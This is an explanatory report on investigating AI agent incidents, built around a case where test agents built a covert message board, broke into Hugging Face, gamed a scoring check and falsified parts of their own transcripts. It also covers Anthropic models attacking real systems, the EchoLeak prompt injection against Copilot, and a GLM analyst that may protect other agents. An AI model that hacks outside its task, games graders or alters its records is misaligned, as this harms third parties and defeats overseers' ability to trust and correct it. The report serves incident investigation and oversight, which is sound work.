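- First hour: Staff switch off automatic deletion on every system the run touched and note the time. If the model can still reach outside systems, they cut its connection immediately. They then pause the run if they can, because shutting a machine down erases its working memory.

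- Hours 1 to 6: They copy the storage of each affected machine before anyone repairs or wipes it. For each copy they calculate a *hash*, a short code that will no longer match if someone alters the data, and send the codes to the standing team. The copies go somewhere that neither the agents nor the people who ran the test can change.

- Hours 6 to 12: They record exactly what was running. This includes the *checkpoint*, which is the saved version of the model, along with its instructions, the safeguards switched on or off, the version of the test software and the network settings.

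- Hours 12 to 24: They restrict access to the copies and log everyone who opens them. They also protect the weights of the model and its close relatives from deletion or further training.

- Day two: They ask victims, suppliers and cloud companies to save their own records, which the developer has no power to freeze. Each employee who was on duty writes down what they saw and decided, before discussing it with colleagues.

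- Day three: They write a first account that keeps observations apart from interpretations, says how confident they are in each interpretation and lists the missing evidence. The 72-hour reporting deadline may fall on the same day, but New York and Illinois let developers amend a report later.

Anthropic's experience shows why the first account of an incident should separate observation from interpretation. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It had inferred this belief from the models' statements in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation. After experiments with edited transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based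 only on the model's statements, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The July account would have needed little correction if Anthropic had reported the statements without claiming to know what the models believed.

### What OpenAI saved and when

OpenAI published detailed dates, so its response can be compared with this schedule. The server in the table below is an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The agents had turned it into a message board and a way to reach the internet.

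| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and save its storage. |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt server comes online, and cybersecurity tests resume. |
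| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message data from the rebuilt server and links the activity to Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work with the main model's family shut down and locks the weights. |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. |

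Part of the mistake on 27 June was how responders classified the activity. They had correctly traced it to a test in which models were supposed to hack things, which may have made it look less alarming. A rule that any unauthorised coordination between agents triggers an investigation would have required them to save the records and call in someone more senior. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board, or see how much it mattered, even after the discoveries of 5 July.

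Saving the storage that day was a good decision, though. OpenAI's chronology of the old server begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the server. Rebuilding it without a copy could have erased much of that history.

By 19 July, agents had again gained administrator access to the systems that held their messages, and OpenAI copied the data a day later. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have avoided that doubt, but OpenAI did not know then that it had an incident.

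Containment also put evidence at risk. Within hours of the 19 July alert, responders were ending processes, deleting accounts that agents had created and wiping compromised machines. They had good reason to hurry because the agents were still gaining access. Wiping a machine destroys any evidence not yet copied, which is why copying comes so early in the schedule above.

Other gaps dated from before the alert, and emergency procedures cannot restore details that a system never recorded. Most of METR's transcripts lacked small portions of the agents' activity, often because a test environment had reset itself. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct. METR estimated those times itself and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

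OpenAI eventually deactivated and encrypted the main model. This protected the weights, but METR could not run the model during its inquiry, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. A preservation plan should therefore specify who can authorise an investigator to use a locked model, and under what conditions.

### Anthropic's search of old test runs

Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, without an alert to prompt it. It saw signs of internet access that day and halted all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the supplier and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July.

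That was fast for a search of 141,006 runs, but the search was incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to decide which transcripts to examine, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

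Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed what it flagged. The wider search found no other incident as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked a similar case in those records, although the search relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

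The missed incident was discovered because an outsider needed a complete set of records. Something similar happened at OpenAI, which first gave METR about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, broader search for any agent that had used the message board produced 1,196. An investigator should ask how a developer chose the records it hands over and be able to request a different search.

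### How long to keep logs

Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Developers often keep records of customers' use for much less time. In 2025, for example, OpenAI by default kept logs for 30 days to detect misuse of its *API*, the connection through which businesses use its models.

Suppose an agent broke into a company's systems on 15 January and the developer kept its logs for 30 days. The record would disappear on 14 February. If someone first became suspicious on 1 August, they would be 168 days too late. If the developer kept logs for six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for systems it classes as high-risk, the record would still expire on 15 July. If it kept them for a year, investigators would have more than five months to find and copy the record.

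Keeping logs for thirty days can be too short even when the developer notices an incident fairly quickly. A log entry from OpenAI's first alert on 27 June would have expired on 27 July, a week after the company identified its models and two days before METR's researchers arrived. Freezing the logs on 20 July would have saved that entry, but entries from before 20 June would already have been lost, and OpenAI has traced the agents' improvised message boards back to May.

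*Zero-retention contracts* leave even less evidence. Under them, the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after returning an answer, so it has no record of them to preserve if something goes wrong. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want these contracts, since stored conversations can leak and courts have sometimes ordered developers to keep chat logs they would otherwise have deleted.

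These privacy concerns are much weaker for a developer's internal tests, which need not contain customers' conversations. All the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 came from such tests. Keeping complete test transcripts for at least two years would require storage space and good security, but that period would have been more than long enough to cover all of these intrusions.

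When customers use a model, the developer could delete the text early and keep a smaller record for a year, with the time, account, model version and any safety alerts. Investigators could use that record to find out which customer to ask, though it would not explain why the model acted as it did. A customer that wants zero retention for an agent with access to outside systems could agree to keep the full log itself for the same period, and to freeze it when the developer or an investigator asks.

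## What investigators need from logs and deployment data

Saved records help only if they contain the details that distinguish one explanation from another. Ezell and colleagues identify these details for AI agents. They borrow their framework from aviation, where investigators can trace an accident from a pilot's slip back to decisions by airline management.

### Three kinds of cause

*System causes* come from how the developer built the agent, so they can produce the same failure for many users. They include the training data and methods, the *system prompt* (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and the *scaffolding* (ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions). In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to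 the system prompt.

*Contextual causes* come from the particular task, tools and information the agent had. For example, a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's orders may give generic advice when the order database limits how many requests it accepts. Its answers are worse even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

*Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how the agent handles its task. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly. A coding agent adding payments to a website might not understand that a subscription must bill the customer repeatedly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

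The Hugging Face break-in had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not set up. An investigator could find the impossible tasks by examining the test, and could find the emphasis on persistence in training documents, but would need the agents' reasoning or messages to discover the mistaken belief.

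### Which records test which causes

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. The table condenses their longer list.

| Record | System cause | Contextual cause | Cognitive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's request, web pages and other outside material | | Yes | |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Yes | | |
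| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | | |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for re-running the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, contents and errors | | Yes | |

Investigators need transcripts or access to the model to test for cognitive errors. Without either, they would have to guess what the agent overlooked or misunderstood, even if the developer gave them every design document it has.

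Change logs are useful when behaviour shifts suddenly, because they show whether the developer had just altered the training, the scaffolding or another component. Investigators also need to know what a tool contained before, during and after the agent used it, such as the items in a shopping basket. The developer may not have all of this information. For example, an agent that operates a web browser may leave a series of page images, which will not show that the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

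### What public facts could not settle about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after security researchers reported it in 2025.

Ezell and colleagues could establish the outline of the incident from public information. Copilot was working with an inbox that an attacker could write to, and its scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious instructions and then failed to stop confidential information from leaving. But they could not tell which cognitive error had occurred. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway.

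The right fix depends on the answer. If the model failed to identify the source of the instructions, labelling outside text more clearly might help. If it identified the source and followed the instructions anyway, better labels would do little, and Microsoft would need to retrain the model or have other software block the action.

The model's reasoning could help settle this, if Microsoft recorded it. Investigators would also need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts passed between Copilot's parts, its outputs, and the change logs for its defences before and after the repair. Without these records, an outsider might confirm that the published attack no longer works but would know much less about whether a slightly different email could succeed.

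### Who did what, and for whom

Investigators need further records when agents share tools or pass work to one another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent security incident should contain. The paper mainly covers attacks on agents, but it suggests that incidents like OpenAI's, in which the agents did the attacking, could be described in the same way.

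Investigators need to know the identity behind each *tool call*, or use of a tool by an agent. An agent may act with a user's permissions or through its own account, and the log should record which. OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for its internal package server, so investigators could not use the credential to tell which agent had done something. METR had to match messages to transcripts, partly by the names agents had given themselves. By 13 July, 19 of the agents had started signing messages with cryptographic keys so that others could verify who wrote them. These signatures identified the authors of roughly 430 messages more reliably than the shared credential could.

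Investigators also need the full chain of delegation, back to the person or agent who made the original request. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Someone who read only one of those nine agents' transcripts would see the work but might not learn who first requested it.

Pustozerova and colleagues also want developers to record everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant a false note there long before the agent acts on it. They distinguish between what an agent was allowed to do and what it did. For instance, a developer may have designed a system so that a person approves every change, but in practice the agent ran unsupervised for hours.

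Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. A browser record may show only where on the screen an agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed the "approve" button. When several agents run in parallel, their clocks may be out of sync, which makes it harder to tell which action caused another. An incident can also arise from how components interact even though each works as designed, so a log of the model alone may contain no obvious fault.

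Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's logging rules for high-risk AI systems do not require specific fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. A company could comply and still be unable to identify who asked an agent to act.

### Records held by other companies

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own systems. According to the company's technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed the agents' actions from logs the agents had left in a *code sandbox*, an online space for running programs.

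The two companies also had to match their records to connect the break-in to OpenAI. OpenAI found the first link, Hugging Face credentials that came from a storage account at another company. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package server. Together these matches made coincidence very unlikely.

Outside records can also help investigators check logs that an agent may have altered, but they rarely contain the agent's reasoning. Hugging Face still lacked that reasoning after OpenAI came forward. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face publicly asked for the agents' traces, and that by late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them. OpenAI might first have to remove live passwords and details of exploitable flaws, but eWeek notes that researchers could study the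 agents' behaviour without them.

### What deployment data adds

Investigators need logs to see what happened in particular runs, and deployment data to help them work out who else might be affected and whether the event was a rare accident or part of a pattern.

Investigators need more than a product name to identify a model. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI said this model came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but had gone through different *post-training*, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Anyone assessing the risk to Astra's users would need to know exactly how the post-training differed.

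Investigators also need to know where each version ran and for whom. OpenAI said that the agents' activity in its internal tests did not affect customer data. When an incident involves a product, deployment records should list the businesses that have built their own services on the model, because their prompts and tools may differ from the developer's. After a change like the one to Grok's system prompt, the records should show when the new prompt went live and which users received it.

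After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results suggest that the safeguards help considerably, but they come from OpenAI's own hacking tests and do not measure how often customers' agents misbehave.

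To estimate how common an event is, an investigator has to know how many times it could have happened. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in the tests, according to METR, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. That is 6% of the agents if there were 20,000, but 1.3% if there were 90,000.

Data on uneventful runs can also point to a cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks pushed agents towards the board, and nobody could have calculated that ratio from records of the attack alone.

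OpenAI also searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. An investigator who saw only the overall rate would have missed this increase. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a broader pattern, so the public evidence on this comes mainly from OpenAI.

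### How METR tested whether its records were complete

The data METR and Redwood Research received show how hard it is to establish even basic facts about an incident of this size. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, but about 87% were fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts and needed to know whether these covered most of the agents involved.

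To find out, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace one. In several of the six cases, the transcript had ended early or lost part of the run when the test environment reset. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded slightly more than 90% of it.

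Those figures are plausible, but the sample was small. With 99 of 100 messages attributed to an agent, the true share could reasonably be from about 95% to nearly 100%. With 93 exact matches, the share of activity recorded could be from 86% to 97%. The method also starts from messages on one board, so it would not reveal an agent that joined the attack without posting there.

The check had already shown that the first set of 285 transcripts was incomplete. In that set, METR found the senders of only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face, and OpenAI's more detailed search later found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR had warned in its draft that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI went on to assemble the larger set.

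The additional transcripts changed the findings. The researchers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their records, and they corrected a basic misreading. A recurring term on the board, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that was organising much of the work.

The researchers estimated the missing times of individual actions by using moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website, as fixed points and estimating the times in between. When they hid a known time and tried to predict it, the typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of some 139,000 predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without any.

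Timing errors of this size would not change the overall account of a five-day attack, but they can obscure who did something first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified a record before the agent whose method spread across the board. It could not tell whether the other agents had ignored these earlier discoveries or its estimated times were wrong.

### Records that agents had falsified

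Agents had partly falsified roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all. Some entries in these transcripts showed a command or a result that did not match what the computer had done. All the cases METR found were obvious tests, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

The 7% is probably an underestimate. A general search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the researchers found them only through follow-up work during their last visit. They then ran a dedicated search, which missed falsification by the agent that had founded the message board. METR could not rule out more skilful tampering, which would have been harder to detect.

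OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it could not address the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, investigators should assume that an agent able to take over the computer it runs on can also affect the record of what it did there.

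The falsification was discovered because the agents discussed it openly in their reasoning and the transcripts still showed their preparations. Future incidents may not leave such evidence. It would be safer to keep a second record of commands and results on a machine the agents cannot reach, so that investigators can compare it with the original. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise recommend storing an agent's inputs and changes to its memory in a tamper-resistant form.

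### Why AI did most of the reading

METR says the transcripts are often many millions of *tokens* long. A token is a short piece of text that a language model processes, about three-quarters of an English word. If the average transcript were five million tokens, or 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to finish one. Reading all 1,300 would take about 160 years of full-time work. The four transcript readers in the example roster could therefore check only passages that software had selected.

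Under the same assumption, the full set contains 6.5 billion tokens. OpenAI limited how many tokens the researchers' AI agents could process each minute and raised the limit on each return visit. The researchers eventually ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for a different kind of behaviour.

| Limit per minute | When it applied | One search of 1,300 transcripts | Twelve searches |
|---|---|---|---|
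| 40 million tokens | First visit | 2 hours 43 minutes | 32 hours 30 minutes |
| 180 million tokens | Second visit | 36 minutes | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| 400 million tokens | Third visit | 16 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

These are minimum times because follow-up questions also use tokens. At the original limit, 12 searches would have taken most of a two-day visit, leaving little time to act on the results. The processing limit, like the number of days on site, therefore affects how many questions an investigator can ask.

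This kind of analysis is expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits over six days. OpenAI's own search was much larger. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the company had examined more than seven billion logs and used three million hours of processor time by early August. Three infrastructure experts estimated the cost at $4 million to $15 million. Even the lowest figure is nearly three times the cost of paying the example team of 17. An outside team would not have to repeat the whole search, but it could easily spend more on computing than on salaries.

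### What the AI analysts got wrong

The researchers' AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than anyone had time to check. For some of the 12 searches, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams, the researchers could not read and use much of the analysis. Some of the errors they caught were serious. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

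Other errors were matters of judgement. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

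Both analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A second copy of the model is likely to make the same mistakes, so it is a weak check on the first. The model might also deceive investigators deliberately, since it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. METR saw no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

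These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. If an AI analyst points to a passage in which an agent discusses fooling the scoring program, a researcher can read it and confirm the finding, but there is no passage to check when the analyst reports finding nothing. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people holds only if GPT-5.6 Sol's searches missed few cases, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that agents falsified records.

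Using a different developer's model would help, but its safety filters might block the work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, and their filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off for METR's researchers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are publicly available, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident. A standing team could also bring one into a developer's offices to check the results without sending the transcripts elsewhere.

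The team could measure how much its AI analysts miss by planting known examples in the data. Suppose it hides 50 falsified entries among the transcripts and the AI analysts find 40, or 80%. If they also report 96 real cases, the true number is probably about 120. This works only if the planted examples are as hard to spot as the real ones, so investigators would still need to read a random sample of passages themselves.

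## When investigators need the model itself

In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model broke into an outside system and later stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The original outcome may therefore have been lucky, although the transcript alone suggests a model that corrects its own mistakes.

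A single transcript can't show how often the behaviour would recur, what would have changed it, or where in training it arose. Investigators need to run experiments on the model to answer those questions, and METR could not run any on the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the argument about access. With *black-box access*, an outsider can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box access* covers the weights, the *activations* (numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) and the ability to train the model further. Casper and colleagues put training data, source code and internal test results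 in a separate category, *outside-the-box access*.

At the time, most publicly known outside audits of leading closed models were black-box. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits miss serious faults because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. These positions are compatible, and black-box access is more useful after an incident than in an ordinary audit because investigators already have an input that produced the failure.

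Outsiders have gained more access since then. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. White-box access has developed more slowly, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models.

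| Question | Experiment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the behaviour recur? | Rerun the incident many times | Black-box, to the same version and settings |
| What would have changed it? | Change one condition and rerun | Black-box, if investigators can edit the transcript |
| Does the stated reasoning match the model's internal state? | Read activations | Grey-box or white-box |
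| Can training bring out the behaviour or remove it? | Train the model further | White-box |
| Where in training did it arise? | Search training records, test earlier versions, retrain without suspect data | White-box plus training records |

### How often the behaviour recurs

Ezell and colleagues say that rerunning an incident requires the same model version and software environment. Investigators also need settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the *random seed*, the starting number for the computer's random number generator.

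Small differences in how a model is run can greatly change the result. An investigator who tried to reproduce the July attack through Codex, for example, would probably have seen few or no break-ins, because Codex's software and system prompt nearly eliminated them in OpenAI's experiments.

Investigators should check that a replay matches the original run before relying on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call for a measured record of how well a restored run matches the original. In their test, all 24 replays agreed with the live run after the researchers restored the exact position in the random number stream. This confirms that the set-up works, but 24 identical replays count as one observation. To estimate how often an outcome occurs, investigators have to let the random numbers vary between replays.

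If the model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1%.

| Runs with no recurrence | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases in 20,000 runs at that rate |
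|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The last column matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. At that scale, behaviour too rare to appear in 300 reruns could still occur hundreds of times.

The formula assumes independent runs, but reruns from the same moment in a transcript share everything that came before it. Anthropic found that repeated samples from the same actions were so highly correlated that taking more would add little precision. Suppose investigators make ten reruns from each of 30 moments, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. A standard correction divides the 300 runs by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, leaving the equivalent of about 55 independent runs. If the behaviour never recurs, the upper bound is about 5.5%.

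Failure to reproduce an incident can also mean that the reconstruction was poor. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes 108 replications of 96 real incidents involving AI agents. The main runs failed to reproduce 51 of them. AI models then read the transcripts to diagnose the failures, and 39 of the 51 were reproduced after changes based on the diagnoses. Investigators should look for faults in the reconstruction before concluding that an incident was a fluke. But if they keep adjusting a reconstruction until the model misbehaves, they may create conditions more likely to cause misbehavior than the original ones, so they should report every change and every failed attempt.

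### Models that recognise a test

Investigators can't safely rerun an attack against a real company, so they have to simulate its systems, and the model may detect the simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of its hacking exercises, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Allowing for chance, its rate under those conditions was probably between 75% and 87%. The rates for two newer models, 31% and 33%, were clearly lower, but too close together to rank the two.

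In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems, and it adds that the AI agent running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Simulations could also understate bad behaviour, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

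More runs won't remove this bias, because the 3/*n* bound applies only to the conditions investigators tested. Investigators can reduce it by reusing outputs from the incident wherever possible. They can also report separate rates for runs where the model described its surroundings as simulated and runs where it didn't, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### What would have changed the outcome

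Investigators can test an explanation of a model's behavior by changing one condition and running it again. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5, which had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. If the model had attacked because of that mistake, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding clues such as genuine-looking certificate information. The clues raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of reruns with or without them. When Anthropic told the model in an added line that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

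Claude Opus 4.7 needed a different remedy because it had attacked a company that it correctly described as real, apparently assuming the exercise allowed this.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Reruns in which it acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

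The 69% includes reruns in which the model only read pages or data. The results are good evidence that the missing safeguard was a clear limit on what the model was authorised to attack, and that more proof the company was real would have made little difference.

Reminders of the permitted targets also worked better when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule given only at the start might have had little effect by the end.

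*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this method to test explanations of a failure. Whoever diagnoses a failed run must name one step and a better action to take there. The environment returns to its state just before that step, the new action replaces the old one, and the agent continues alone. The diagnosis's score depends on how often the agent completes the task over several replays. Investigators could compare rival explanations this way. However, a successful replacement doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, because a good enough action might rescue a run that had gone wrong for another reason.

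Edited transcripts have weaknesses too. They still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may continue. The model may also detect that someone else wrote part of its supposed history, a problem called prefill awareness. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, such as stealing weights. Models rarely acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong, even when they did not continue them. Investigators should therefore measure both what a model does next and what it says about the transcript.

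Investigators can interrupt a run and ask the model questions, but its answers depend heavily on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note. Such answers can suggest experiments, but they are weak evidence by themselves.

### What activations can add

Activations might show whether a model's stated reasoning was sincere. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into written descriptions, and another that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points in the incident. At 44 of those points (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real.

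This could mean that the model had doubts it never wrote down. But the translation tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers placed more trust in chains of thought and answers to questions, which they had more experience interpreting.

Casper and colleagues had hoped for stronger evidence from this kind of access. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could detect the user's politics in the model's activations, that would be better evidence against flattery than any number of answers that showed none. The Mythos 5 question was harder because it concerned what the model believed at a particular moment. For now, activations seem more useful for choosing the next experiment than for determining what a model believed.

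### Where in training it arose

Investigators can train a model further to test whether a suspected cause can produce the behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to *reward hack*, meaning to get a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. It then put that version and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The altered version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the others never did. The experiment makes reward hacking a plausible cause of such attacks, but it can't establish what happened when OpenAI trained its model.

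Tracing the origin of a model's behaviour requires the developer's training records. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's records for episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It found such reasoning in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. This reasoning became less common as training went on, which is evidence against the explanation that training steadily rewarded it.

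The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Repeating a frontier model's entire training would be extremely expensive, but investigators can start from a saved checkpoint and train two copies that differ in one respect. Anthropic made a similar comparison after the incidents, though it suspected missing data. It had trained the released Mythos 5 without tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle.

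Anthropic trained two branches from a checkpoint midway through training. One became the released model, and the other received more of these tasks. Anthropic then scored the checkpoint and both branches for biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the branch with the extra tasks 2.8. Anthropic concluded that leaving the tasks out had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though it found no single root cause. The comparison may be imperfect because the company had also changed how it rewarded clarifying questions in the released version.

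An outside team could hardly carry out further training on a model alone. Casper and colleagues note that even modest further training needs precisely configured code and settings that developers may take weeks or months to refine. Investigators could instead write down the experiment and the result each explanation predicts, then observe while the developer's engineers run it. Investigators should choose the checkpoint and the data, because a developer could otherwise avoid the comparison most likely to embarrass it.

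### Access without a copy

Developers have good reasons to be wary of these requests. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and training records may contain the developer's most valuable trade secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Outside evaluators can also expose sensitive data by mistake. METR accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database meant only for less sensitive material, and a bug left the database open to outside queries until an independent security researcher reported the bug.

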